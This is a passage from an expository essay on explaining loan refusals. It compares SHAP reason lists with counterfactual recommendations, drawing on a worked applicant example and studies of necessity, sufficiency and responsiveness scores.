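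The applicant's own mismatch depends on the reference, the costs and the limits on what can change, all at once. Altering any one of them gives the letter and the website a factor in common:

| What is different | Reasons in the letter | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | History, utilisation | Earn $2,000 more |
| Reference: people who barely pass and have young files | Income, utilisation | Earn $2,000 more |
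| Cost: a standard deviation of income takes 1.5 times the effort of one of utilisation | History, utilisation | Cut utilisation to 10% |
| Actionability: the applicant could lengthen their history at will | History, utilisation | Add five years of history |

None of the original settings is a mistake, though the equal costs are the most open to question.

Changing only the reference values an applicant is compared with can change the main reason given for a refusal. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, simulated a lender using records from Lending Club, a US loan platform. One refused applicant had asked for $16,122 more than the average borrower and earned $9,065 less. They then replaced the averages with values predicted from approved applicants who were otherwise similar. Compared with these values, the loan was only $123 too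 large, while income was $32,568 too low, so the main reason changed from the loan to the income. Part of that change was built in, because the prediction used the monthly instalment, which was almost a fixed share of the loan amount since all the loans had the same rate and term.

### Explaining a score and explaining a decision

A model produces a number, and the bank's decision depends only on whether that number reaches the pass mark. SHAP normally divides up the number among the features. The importance scores account for all 43 points between the applicant and the average person, although 20 would have been enough to pass. In a worked example by Nair and colleagues, the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of default is 25 percent or less, but the reference point has a chance of 1.6 percent. Much of the gap that the reasons explain is therefore below 25 percent, where the applicant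 would already be approved.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that a factor can dominate the score and have no effect on the decision. They take three yes/no factors, A, B and C, all equal to 1, and the score

A + B + 10AC + 10BC

The decision is positive if the score is at least 1. Here the score is 22, and SHAP, using zeros as the reference, assigns 6 points each to A and B and 10 to C. Yet C never changes the decision. If either A or B is present, the score is at least 1 without C, and if both are absent, C adds nothing.

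One remedy is to apply SHAP to the decision itself, counted as 1 or 0. C then scores zero, as it should. But the remedy fails for another of their models:

A + B − 2AB − AC − BC + 3ABC

The score is 1 with all three factors present and 0 without C, so removing C alone reverses the decision. But C's SHAP importance score is zero. SHAP averages a factor's effect over all six orders in which the factors can be added. C turns a negative decision positive in two of these orders, turns a positive one negative in two, and changes nothing in the other two.

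Importance scores also don't show whether one change is enough. In the Lending Club simulation, another refused applicant could have got the loan with either an average loan amount or an average income. When the researchers tightened the cut-off for default risk by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both. SHAP, applied to the decision and restricted to those two factors, gave each a score of 0.5 in both situations. Similarly, if the invented bank raised its pass mark from 45 to 55, its letter would stay the same, but the applicant would still be refused after paying off the cards completely, with 50 points.

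However, this distinction does not account for the applicant's mismatch. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of factors, with no unneeded members, that reverses the decision when each is reset to a reference value. Resetting the applicant's history to the average 12 years gives 61 points, a pass, while resetting income and utilisation together gives only 32. Credit history is therefore the only explanation of the decision, and it is also the first reason in the letter. In an additive formula like the bank's, the top reason always belongs to at least one such set if any exists, because swapping it in for another member can only raise the score. A factor like C requires *interactions*, where the effect of one factor depends on another, and large collections of decision trees contain many of these.

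Cost and actionability separate the website from the letter in this case. Fernández-Loría and colleagues can include both by making their search favour the largest change in score per unit of cost. They give the example of a man warned that he has a high risk of heart attack. It may be true that he would not have been warned if he were a woman, but this is useless to him, so the search can assign an infinite cost to changing sex and look for lower-cost changes in his habits.

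### Necessity and sufficiency

Mothilal and colleagues trace the difference to two meanings of "cause". They start from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's work on what it means for one event to cause another, and define two measures for a factor's present value:

- *Necessity* is how often the decision changes when this factor changes and the others stay as they are.
- *Sufficiency* is how often the decision stays the same when this factor keeps its value and the others vary.

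Counterfactual methods search for a change that reverses the decision. If changing one factor alone reverses it, that is evidence that the factor was necessary for the decision. SHAP and LIME hold a person's value for a factor fixed and measure the model's output while other values vary, which is closer to a test of whether the factor is sufficient. Mothilal and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of explanation are complementary and that a good explanation needs both necessity and sufficiency.

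One example is a model that outputs 1 when 0.45a + 0.1b is at least 0.5, where a and b lie between 0 and 1. In the case being explained, both equal 1, so the total is 0.55. Lowering either a to 0.88 or b to 0.49 reverses the output. SHAP, with the training data as reference, scored a at 0.69 and b at 0.28. DiCE, a method that generates several varied counterfactuals at once, changed a in 97.5 percent of its counterfactuals and b in 96.7 percent, which makes the two look equally important.

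The exact figures are easy to work out if a and b are spread evenly over their range:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: output changes when only this factor varies | 89% | 50% |
| Sufficiency: output stays at 1 when only this factor is held | 50% | 11% |

Factor a leads on both measures, so the example shows a difference in degree, not a reversed ranking. Necessity doesn't explain DiCE's near-tie, since a is well ahead on that measure too. The near-tie comes from counting how often the search changed a factor, even when the change was small or unnecessary.

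The same calculation is possible for the loan applicant if we assume that the three factors vary independently and follow bell curves with the bank's averages and standard deviations. The bank then refuses about 23 percent of people overall.

| Factor | Importance score | Refused if only this value is held (sufficiency) | Approved if only this value varies (necessity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | −36 | 75% | 75% |
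| Utilisation | −5 | 26% | 12% |
| Income | −2 | 22% | 12% |

Credit history ranks first in every column of the table. A bank that replaced its importance scores with a measure of necessity would still name history as the main reason, and the website would still recommend a raise. Income ties with utilisation on necessity, and ranks first only when the limits on change and the assumed difficulty of each change are included. The distinction between necessity and sufficiency is real, and Mothilal and colleagues found in experiments that top-ranked factors often did poorly on both, but the distinction doesn't explain every mismatch.

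The link between counterfactuals and necessity also depends on how strictly one defines the term. In the strict sense, a factor is necessary if any change to its value, with the others held fixed, would change the decision. The applicant's three-year history fails that test, because four years would still mean a refusal. The counterfactual shows instead that *eight* years would be enough for approval. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* separates these two kinds of statement and finds that nearly all existing methods produce the second, a set of new values sufficient for a different outcome. A strict *sufficient reason* for the refusal is a set of values that guarantees it whatever the other factors are. For the applicant, it has to include all three values, since a high enough income, a long enough history or a low enough utilisation would each have led to approval.

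### How far SHAP measures sufficiency

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) states precisely how SHAP relates to sufficiency. When SHAP explains a yes/no decision, the quantity v(S) in its formula is the sufficiency of the set S, which is the chance of the same decision when the factors in S keep their values and the rest vary. A factor's importance score is the average amount it adds to the sufficiency of sets of other factors, not its own sufficiency.

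In Mothilal and colleagues' example, the SHAP score for a is the average of two gains. With neither factor held, the output is 1 in about 3 percent of cases, and holding a raises this to 50 percent, a gain of 47 points. With b already held, holding a raises the chance from 11 percent to 100 percent, a gain of 89 points. The average is 0.68, close to the 0.69 that Mothilal and colleagues obtained from sampled data. The second gain equals the necessity of a in the table above, because adding a factor when all the others are in place measures how often the decision would change without it. For two factors, then, SHAP gives half its weight to necessity. For n factors, necessity gets a weight of 1/n, as does what a factor achieves alone, and the remaining terms lie somewhere between the two.

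The scores again depend heavily on the reference. When Mothilal and colleagues used the median instead of the training data as the reference, a scored 1 and b scored 0. With a at 1 and b at its median of 0.5, the total just reaches the threshold, so b appears to contribute nothing, although lowering b slightly further would reverse the output.

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a sharper difference between SHAP and sufficiency. A model checks film reviews for three phrases in order, rating a review 0.9 if it contains "very good", 0.7 if it contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good", and 0 otherwise. A review containing both "nice" and "very good" gets 0.9, and the words "very" and "good" are sufficient for that rating. SHAP, however, gives "good" 0.417, "nice" 0.367 and "very" only 0.116, because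 "nice" would have mattered if "good" had been missing. Camburu and colleagues regard both explanations as true to the model. They suggest that the two together might give a better understanding of it, and they would leave the choice between them to informed users.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) are much more critical, concluding in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as a measure of importance. Their example is a model with four yes/no factors that outputs 1 only when the first is 0 and exactly one of the others is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0. Changing any one of the last three to 1 changes the output to 1, but if those three stay at 0, the output is 0 whatever the first factor is. Yet the first factor has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, 0.17 against −0.12 for each of the others.

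The practical importance of this for lenders is less clear. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every possible model with four yes/no factors, except the two that always give the same answer. In 62 percent of the models, a factor irrelevant in this sense outranked a relevant one in at least one case. This happened in about 10 percent of all cases, and in about 1 percent when both factors also had to push the output in the same direction, as the reasons in a refusal letter do. Most of these models are also far more erratic than anything a bank would use. Still, the result shows that a high SHAP score doesn't guarantee relevance to the decision, so SHAP can't simply be equated with sufficiency.

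A lender can't choose an explanation just by asking which is most accurate, because accuracy also has several definitions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the highlighted factors and checks whether the output stays the same, and another removes them and checks whether it changes sharply. They think the setting has to justify the choice of test. When they examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons in refusal letters, they found that the letters' purpose and rules supported some of the procedure's choices but didn't settle others.

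### Justification and guidance

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argue that the two explanations serve different purposes. Principal reasons justify the decision to a refused person, who deserves to know what counted against them whether or not they can do anything about it. Counterfactuals offer guidance for getting a different decision next time. The two comparisons that US regulators suggest fit the first purpose. Both measure an applicant against the average of a group of people instead of the pass mark, so they tend to pick out the applicant's most extreme deficiencies and not the near misses that would be easiest to put right.

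A factor that nobody can change may therefore belong in a list of reasons but not in advice. Barocas and colleagues warn that an explanation restricted to easy changes could hide that a decision depended largely on race or another fixed characteristic. The person might then believe that they could have changed the outcome. Preventing this is particularly important in credit law, because the American statute that requires lenders to explain refusals is a law against discrimination.

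Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, make the same point with a 65-year-old who is refused a loan mainly because of age. Telling the applicant that they would have got the loan if they were five to ten years younger explains the decision but doesn't help them. Telling them to owe $50,000 less and earn $20,000 more is advice they might follow, but it hides the main reason and shifts responsibility from the bank to the applicant. They argue that this advice does not aim at an understanding of the decision. They accept that understanding and advice are different aims, and conclude that explanations aimed at understanding are ethically preferable.

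Guidance also requires assumptions that justification does not. Barocas and colleagues point out that factors do not map neatly onto actions. Suppose a lender scores income and length of employment, and advises someone to earn more. A new job brings a higher salary but resets the length of employment, so the person may be refused again. Someone who waits for a raise gains on both factors and needs a smaller raise than the lender advised. If the advice doesn't mention length of employment, the person has no warning against changing jobs.

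The loan applicant faces a milder version of this. If finding the extra income takes two years, the applicant will also have two more years of credit history, worth 8 points, and will need to earn only $1,200 more instead of $2,000. The letter and the advice share no factors, but an applicant who spends two years following the advice also improves the main factor in the letter, the length of their credit history.

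The two explanations also concern decisions made at different times. The reasons in a letter explain a decision the bank has already made, so nothing it does later can make them false. A recommendation is about a future decision, and lenders routinely retrain their models, so an applicant who spends two years raising their income may find that the pass mark has moved. A recommendation can also go wrong if the model doesn't reward steady progress. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so someone who overshoots the target is worse off. Lenders also set interest rates, so a change that gets an applicant approved may only get them an expensive loan.

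### Readers who don't know there are two questions

The loan officer's defence works only if the applicant knows what each explanation is about, and the bank has not told them. Both calculations were correct, but a lay reader can still misread them. Someone who takes the letter as advice may spend years on a factor that cannot bring approval by itself, a problem Cheon and colleagues call "reasons without recourse". If the applicant instead takes the website as the reason for the refusal, they may never learn how heavily the bank weighs credit history.

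Defenders of the view can reply that this is a fault of presentation. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh distinguish finding the main reasons for a decision from making them understandable, and note that researchers often treat the two tasks as one. The bank could keep both calculations and add a line to the letter explaining that its reasons come from a comparison with all applicants, and a line to the website explaining that its advice was chosen only from changes the applicant can make. Forcing the two to match would remove the puzzle, but it would make the letter less accurate or the advice harder to act on.

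The reply works for the invented applicant because the cause of the mismatch is known. But it is easy to misuse, since a bank can say "different questions" about any mismatch, including one caused by random error in the importance scores. A bank can also say it after searching through thousands of counterfactuals for one that suited it, a practice that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare to researchers trawling through data for a publishable result. A bank that relies on this defence should be able to name the comparison group, costs and limits it used, and show which of them would have to change for the letter and the advice to agree.

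## The view that importance should be measured by what would change the decision

A bank could also reduce the mismatch by changing how it chooses its reasons. SHAP ranks credit history first whether or not the applicant can change it. Some researchers would keep the letter and its short list, but rank the factors by how much changing them could do to reverse the refusal. The reasons and the advice would then come from the same possible changes, so they would usually share factors.

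There are several ways to turn this idea into a score, and they give different answers even for the bank's simple formula.

### How often a factor changes

*Change frequency* is the share of a person's counterfactuals in which a factor's value differs from the person's own. Suppose the bank's software finds three counterfactuals for the applicant, each scoring exactly 45:

| Monthly income | Credit history | Utilisation |
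|---|---|---|
| $5,800 | 3 years | 50% |
| $3,800 | 3 years | 10% |
| $5,700 | 3 years | 48% |

Income and utilisation change in two of the three, so each has a frequency of 67 percent. History has a frequency of zero and drops off the list.

The tie is misleading, as in Mothilal and colleagues' example, because a fall in utilisation of 2 percentage points counts as much as one of 40. *FLEX* (Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark, 2025) addresses this by counting a change only if it exceeds a chosen share of the factor's range in the data. With a threshold of 5 percent, the applicant's score for utilisation drops to 33 percent, while the score for income stays at 67 percent. FLEX also records the average size of the changes.

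FLEX can average the frequencies over everyone the model turned down, or over a "region" of similar people. A bank could use the regional version to learn which factors most often keep applicants with short credit histories from being approved. That would help the staff who design loan products more than it would help any one applicant.

Keshtmand and colleagues tried the method on 4,269 loan applications, using DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals for each of 200 refused applicants. The credit score changed in 76 percent of the counterfactuals, the length of the loan in 20 percent and the amount in 16 percent. SHAP ranked the same three factors highest, in the same order. The rankings differed further down, with annual income fourth by SHAP and seventh by change frequency, and the number of dependants ninth by SHAP and joint fourth by change frequency. DiCE changed the number of dependants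 in 8 percent of the counterfactuals, although hardly anyone would do this to get a loan. A list based on counterfactuals can include such impractical changes unless the search is set up to exclude them.

Their other test used 12,316 traffic accidents in Addis Ababa and looked for changes that would turn a prediction of a severe accident into a minor one. They compared how often each feature changed within two regions with how often it changed across the whole dataset, and found correlations of only 0.35 for experienced drivers and 0.50 for inexperienced ones. Each region contained just five accidents, so chance could account for much of the difference. For drivers with more than ten years' experience, 42 percent of the counterfactuals changed their experience, which could only mean reducing it, so the frequency needs to be reported with the direction of change. Keshtmand and colleagues suggest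 that these drivers may be overconfident, but a quirk of the model could produce the same result.

Frequencies can also give credit to changes that do nothing. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, illustrate this with a model that has six yes/no factors. It refuses anyone who has factor 1 together with either factor 2 or both of factors 3 and 4. A person with all six is refused, and one counterfactual removes the first five. Change frequency treats those five as equally important, even though the model ignores factor 5. Applying Shapley's rule to the decision, with this counterfactual as the reference, separates them:

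| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share by change frequency | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 |
| Share by Shapley's rule | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |

Factor 1 gets the largest share because removing it is enough to reverse the refusal. The paper proves that if the counterfactuals contain no unneeded changes, the two methods agree once the frequencies are scaled to add up to one. Undoing any of the changes in such a counterfactual brings back the refusal, so the factors changed in it deserve equal credit.

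But removing unneeded changes doesn't solve the problem in the applicant's third counterfactual. The applicant fails without the extra $1,900 and also fails, by one point, without the 2-point cut in utilisation, so both methods give the two changes equal credit. The bank has to look at the score as well as the decision to tell the changes apart.

### Counterfactual SHAP

Counterfactual SHAP, which Albini and colleagues proposed in 2021, does look at the score. It keeps the SHAP formula and replaces the reference data. Instead of comparing the applicant with people in general, it compares them with their own counterfactuals. It also gives each factor a direction:

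direction of factor i = sign of (average value in the counterfactuals − the person's value)

A plus sign means the factor should go up and a minus sign means it should go down.

Take the two single changes open to the applicant as the reference data. With income in hundreds of dollars, these are (58, 3, 50) and (38, 3, 10), and their average is (48, 3, 30). The importance scores are:

- income: 1 × (38 − 48) = −10, direction up
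- utilisation: −0.5 × (50 − 30) = −10, direction down
- history: 4 × (3 − 3) = 0, no direction

The scores add up to −20, which matches the amount the applicant needs to pass. The original scores added up to −43. The letter could now give low income and high card utilisation as the reasons, and the website also recommends a change in income.

The new letter leaves out credit history only because both counterfactuals keep it at three years. In their experiments, Albini and colleagues used the 100 most similar people whom the model had accepted. Real people make realistic comparisons, but the applicant may not be able to become like them. When the applicant was compared with people who barely pass and have short credit histories, history still scored −4 because theirs was a year longer on average. A bank that wants to keep unchangeable factors off the list has to hold them fixed when it generates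 the counterfactuals.

Like other importance scores, the two scores of −10 don't show that either change is enough by itself. Making half of each change would also work under the bank's formula, since $4,800 a month and 30 percent utilisation give exactly 45 points. But with a collection of decision trees, a record halfway between two acceptable ones may be unacceptable.

To test the method, Albini and colleagues devised a measure they call *counterfactual-ability*. It assumes that a person reads the list and changes only the top few factors that counted against them, each in the stated direction, until the decision reverses. The main version divides the person's effort among these factors at random, because people differ in what they find hard. The better list is the one that leads to approval with the smaller total change in the factors, measured in percentiles.

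They compared lists for up to 4,000 people or items with bad outcomes in each of three datasets: home-equity loans from the credit-scoring company FICO, Lending Club loans, and wines rated for quality. The strongest alternative was SHAP with reference data sampled from all cases with the good outcome. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Counterfactual SHAP led to an easier change, minus the percentage in which it led to a harder one.

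| Factors changed | FICO | Lending Club | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | +7.9 |
| 2 | +3.7 | +1.6 | +15.3 |
| 3 | +6.3 | +5.0 | +15.2 |
| 5 | +6.4 | +17.1 | +9.7 |

Counterfactual SHAP did better when people changed several factors. When they changed only the first factor on the list, it did slightly worse than the competing method on the FICO data and clearly worse on the Lending Club data. It also needs a good number of counterfactuals. With only one, the FICO result for five factors fell from +6.4 to −31.7. That drop is a reason for a bank not to use its website's one recommendation as the only reference point, even though the letter would then match the website perfectly, with −20 for income and nothing for the rest. However, the single counterfactual in the FICO test was the nearest accepted person, not a tailored recommendation.

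The margins are modest, given that the test favours the method. Albini and colleagues used percentiles to measure both how similar people were and how much effort a change required, so Counterfactual SHAP searched for references that were close on the same scale that determined the result. Albini and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict how people will use an explanation, and their test involved no readers.

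The test also did not consider whether people could make the changes. If the bank's factors follow bell curves, five more years of credit history would move the applicant up 19 percentiles, while $2,000 more a month in income would move them up 44. Counterfactual-ability treats the smaller move as easier, so it would rate the original letter, which put credit history first, above a letter that put income first, even though credit history is the one factor the bank says the applicant can't change.

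### Dividing the credit for one change

A bank could instead start from its recommendation and measure how much each part contributes. If it advises the applicant to earn $1,000 more and cut utilisation to 30 percent, each change supplies 10 of the 20 points. A list of reasons made this way can't conflict with the recommendation, because only the factors in the recommendation get credit.

Dividing credit among the changed factors is harder when they interact. Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, apply Shapley's rule to the changed factors alone. In their example, a 20-year-old who earns $1,200 applies for a credit card and scores 0.2, below the required 0.5. At 28 and with a salary of $4,000, the applicant would score 0.95. Salary gets 53.3 percent of the credit for the improvement and age gets 46.7 percent.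 This method takes much less computation than ordinary SHAP. If a counterfactual changes three of a model's 20 factors, there are eight combinations to check instead of more than a million, and there is no reference sample to choose.

Shapley's rule divides any joint effect equally. Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, argue that the division should depend on how the effect builds up as the factors move. They break each change into small steps and apply Shapley's rule to the steps. Suppose the score contains the term x₁x₂² and both factors go from 0 to 1. The term rises from 0 to 1, and neither factor can raise it without the other, so an equal division gives each a half. But if both factors move together and have reached the value t, a small further step in x₁ adds t² per unit and a small step in x₂ adds 2t². Adding up the steps gives

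- x₁: ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3
- x₂: ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3

The squared factor gets twice the credit because the term responds to it twice as strongly all the way along.

Belahcen and Mussard applied this method to German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan records. For one applicant, a successful counterfactual changed four factors. The checking account's share of the improvement rose from 51 percent under equal division to 67 percent under this method, and credit history fell from second place to third, behind loans from other lenders. The two methods ordered the factors differently for only 17 of 138 low-scoring applicants (12.3 percent).

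When the order does change, it is not obvious which order is better for the applicant. The calculation assumes that all the factors move towards their targets at the same pace, but someone might open a checking account this week and spend years repairing their credit history. Some changes, such as a switch from one category to another, have no intermediate steps, so Belahcen and Mussard blend the model's outputs for the two categories. If every factor in the change is of this kind, importance is again divided equally among them.

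Neither method assesses whether the counterfactual it is given is good advice. The 20-year-old in the credit card example would have to wait eight years to act on nearly half of the explanation. For the loan applicant, the website recommends changing only income, so income would get all 20 points and be the only reason in the letter. The letter and website would agree, but the applicant wouldn't learn from either that paying down the cards would also work.

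### Responsiveness scores

Cheon and colleagues give up dividing credit altogether. Their *responsiveness score* is the probability that a random change to one factor, within the limits on what the person can do, brings the wanted decision:

μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) )

Aⱼ(x) contains every possible change to factor j, together with its side effects, such as the extra age that comes with a longer account history. A score of 0 means that no change to factor j is enough by itself to alter the decision, and a score of 1 means that every change is.

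In their illustration, a 24-year-old with three existing loans and no guarantor applies for credit. The applicant could cut these loans to two, one or none, and the model approves the application with two or none but not with one. The number of loans therefore scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because nobody can change it.

For the invented applicant, suppose income could take any value from $3,800 to $8,000 and utilisation any value from 0 to 50 percent. Income has to reach at least $5,800, which leaves $2,200 of the $4,200 range, so it scores about 52 percent. Utilisation has to be 10 percent or lower, so it scores 20 percent. The methods so far compare as follows:

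| Measure | Income | Utilisation | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with the average person | −2 | −5 | −36 |
| Change frequency, three counterfactuals | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| Counterfactual SHAP, two counterfactuals | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Responsiveness | 52% | 20% | 0% |

Cheon and colleagues justify the random change by pointing out that letters don't say how far to move a factor. If people have to guess, the most responsive factor gives them the best chance of success. But people don't guess evenly across a range. The applicant is far more likely to find an extra $200 a month than an extra $4,000, so 52 percent greatly overstates their chances of getting the loan by raising their income.

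The ranking also depends on where the range ends. If the most the applicant could earn were $6,000, income would score only 9 percent and utilisation would come first. The two would tie if the maximum were $6,300. Whether a score is zero is a safer guide, because it depends only on whether the range includes a value that would change the decision. Cheon and colleagues also describe a version that accounts for how difficult each change is, but someone then has to estimate that difficulty.

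To calculate the scores, an analyst needs the *reachable set*, meaning all the records a person could have after changing the factor. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) introduced these sets to check whether a person has any route to approval. The sets depend on the person and the limits but not on the model, so a bank can build them once and use them to compare several models. If the factors take only certain values, the score is exact, because a solver can find one possible change, exclude it and search again until none remain.

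For factors that vary continuously, the analyst draws changes at random, discards any that break the limits and runs the model on the rest. The share approved estimates the score. Cheon and colleagues drew 500 changes for each factor, so if a factor's true score were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no approvals would be less than one in a hundred. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) extends the sampling to changes with uncertain side effects, such as a larger checking balance that may come with larger savings.

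Each score is based on changing one factor alone, so the scores miss combinations. Suppose the bank raised the pass mark to 55 and the applicant could earn no more than $6,000. Earning $6,000 would bring them to 47 points and paying off the cards completely would bring them to 50, so both factors would score zero. A list of responsive factors would then be empty, even though the applicant could still get the loan by earning $5,500 and cutting utilisation to 24 percent.

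### How often reason lists contain a responsive factor

Cheon and colleagues used these scores to check the lists that lenders typically produce. They trained models on three public datasets: FICO home-equity loans, German Credit, and Give Me Some Credit, which has records of about 120,000 borrowers. They split continuous factors into yes/no thresholds, such as income of at least $5,000 a month, so they could go through every possible change. For each rejected applicant, they listed the four factors with the highest SHAP or LIME scores and checked whether changing any one of them alone would get the applicant approved.

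Logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of the factors into a probability, refused 56.1 percent of the people in the FICO data. These people fell into three groups:

- 41.0 percent had at least one responsive factor
- 36.8 percent could get approval only by changing two or more factors together
- 22.2 percent had no way to get approval

No responsive factor appeared in 77.3 percent of the SHAP lists or 92.7 percent of the LIME lists. These figures make the methods look worse than they are, because 59 percent of refused people had no responsive factor to list. Among the 41 percent who had one, SHAP listed a responsive factor for about 55 percent and LIME for about 18 percent. SHAP still missed nearly half of the people it could have helped, but most of the 77.3 percent comes from the model and the limits on change, and no method of choosing reasons could remove that part.

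The obvious fix is to remove the factors that nobody can change and list the highest-ranked of those that remain. Cheon and colleagues also tried this. All the figures below are percentages of refused people and are for logistic regression.

| | FICO | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a responsive factor | 41.0 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| SHAP list included one | 22.7 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
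| SHAP list, actionable factors only | 29.7 | 34.9 | 66.9 |
| LIME list included one | 7.3 | 8.3 | 34.5 |
| LIME list, actionable factors only | 23.2 | 40.6 | 44.0 |

Filtering helped in every case. The filtered SHAP lists reached 92 percent of the people who had a responsive factor on Give Me Some Credit, 72 percent on the FICO data and only 47 percent on German Credit. The unfiltered SHAP lists also did worst on German Credit, where only 9 of the 36 factors are changeable. Filtering is only a partial solution because it removes factors that people in general can't change, but doesn't check whether changing a remaining factor would be enough for a particular person. It would work for the invented applicant, because removing history from the list leaves utilisation and income, and changing either can secure the loan.

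Cheon and colleagues' own lists contain only responsive factors by definition, since they leave out everything with a score of zero. As a result, the 59 percent of refused people in the FICO data with no such factor get no list. When someone has no route to approval, Cheon and colleagues would tell developers or regulators and withhold the explanation, which they think could only mislead. They would warn people who need a combination of changes not to treat the factors as independent. But American lenders have to give every refused applicant the principal reasons, so they can't withhold the explanation. Someone with no route to approval may also find the reasons useful, if only to decide whether to try a different lender.

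The share of refused people who had no way to get approved varied widely by model. On the FICO data, it was 22.2 percent with logistic regression, 31.3 percent with a random forest and 53.1 percent with XGBoost (the last two combine many decision trees). A lender that wants to give useful advice with its refusals may therefore achieve more by comparing models than by comparing explanations.

These estimates favor lenders. Cheon and colleagues imposed only indisputable limits on what people could change, so some of the changes they allowed may be unrealistic. In the FICO data, for example, they let people raise the average age of their accounts, which mostly requires waiting. Stricter limits would leave fewer people with a responsive factor, and therefore fewer whom SHAP could have helped. That would change how much of the failure can be attributed to SHAP.

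Knowing that a factor is responsive may still not be enough. Cheon and colleagues ran a second analysis on Give Me Some Credit, using XGBoost and without splitting the continuous factors. One person using 99 percent of their available credit would be approved if they cut this to 66 percent, but not if they cut it to 55 percent. Another earned $4,100 a month and would be approved only if they earned at least $581 less. Fewer than 7 percent of the SHAP and LIME lists included a factor that was responsive, kept working beyond some threshold and had to change in the direction most people would expect. No list consisted entirely of such factors.

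A list of features that shows what would change the decision would therefore need to include the amount and direction of each change, which would make it very close to a recommendation. The advice could still be unreasonable. For example, if a bank's model would approve an applicant only at a lower income, telling the applicant to earn less would reflect the model accurately, but the bank would do better to fix the model.

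### What a list of changeable factors leaves out

Leaving credit history off the letter could hurt the applicant. Suppose the credit bureau has dated the applicant's first account ten years too late, so that they actually have 13 years of history. With the correct figure, they would score 38 + 52 − 25 = 65 and pass easily. The original letter lists credit history first, which gives them a reason to check their file. With the new letter, they might try to earn $2,000 more a month when correcting the date would have been enough.

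Such a list can also hide discrimination, as Barocas and colleagues warned. In another of Cheon and colleagues' illustrations, the most accurate model approves people under 60 who have enough savings and refuses everyone aged 60 or over. An older applicant has no responsive factor, so the method would flag the case. But if older people could get the loan by finding a guarantor, the list would show "guarantor" and give no sign of the age rule.

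Cheon and colleagues recognise that explanations are also used to reveal discrimination and errors. They reply that many of these other aims have their own tools, such as audits and fairer modelling methods for discrimination, and that an explanation meant to help people get approval should be designed for that purpose. This reply is less convincing for errors in a person's file, because an audit of the model won't reveal that one applicant's account has the wrong date, and often only the applicant can spot the mistake.

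Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give a philosophical basis for separating the aims of recourse and contestation. Recourse concerns a future decision, whereas contestation aims to get a past one revoked, which requires information showing that it was faulty. They consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data, partly because the person has to detect the errors. "You would have been approved with $2,000 more a month" can be true even if the bank has the wrong date for the applicant's first account.

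They propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. The applicant could enter their details as they know them, including 13 years of history, and see the refusal turn into an approval. This would work even if the error were in a factor too minor to appear in any list of reasons. Showing applicants the data the bank used could also catch such mistakes, and would not require access to the model.

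A conventional reason list can also leave errors unnoticed, because it draws attention to a wrong value only if that value ranks near the top. Importance scores are a poor guide to responsiveness, and Cheon and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that equally responsive factors can receive different scores. Neither list is a good substitute for the other, which supports sending both.

The bank would add a second list, containing income and utilisation, to the applicant's letter. That list would agree with the website. The two lists in the letter would still differ, but the bank could explain the purpose of each in a heading.

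## The view that both explanations should be built to agree

Listing the reasons and the advice under separate headings would be accurate, but the applicant would still have to work out how they fit together. A bank could instead change the calculations so that the two agree. It could use importance scores to guide the search for a recommendation, which changes the advice on the website but not the reasons in the letter. Or it could derive both explanations from one source, such as a scorecard or a logical analysis of the model. Most of the researchers who developed these methods had other goals, such as shorter advice, so their tests rarely measure agreement.

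### Steering the search towards important factors

The search for the nearest counterfactual takes no account of importance. Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*, saw a practical drawback in this: recommendations often change many factors at once and become hard to take in. They put a weight θⱼ on each factor in the distance that Wachter and colleagues use:

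Σⱼ θⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

MADⱼ is factor j's median absolute deviation. The smaller the weight, the less a change in that factor counts, so a search that favours important factors has to give them small weights. One simple choice is to divide each distance by the factor's importance score, ignoring the sign. For the loan applicant, with the standard deviation as the yardstick, the single changes then compare as follows:

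| Change | Standard deviations | Divided by importance (compared with the average person) | Divided by importance (compared with people who barely pass and have young files) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn $2,000 more | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Cut utilisation to 10% | 1.60 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Add five years of history (not possible) | 0.83 | 0.023 | 0.21 |

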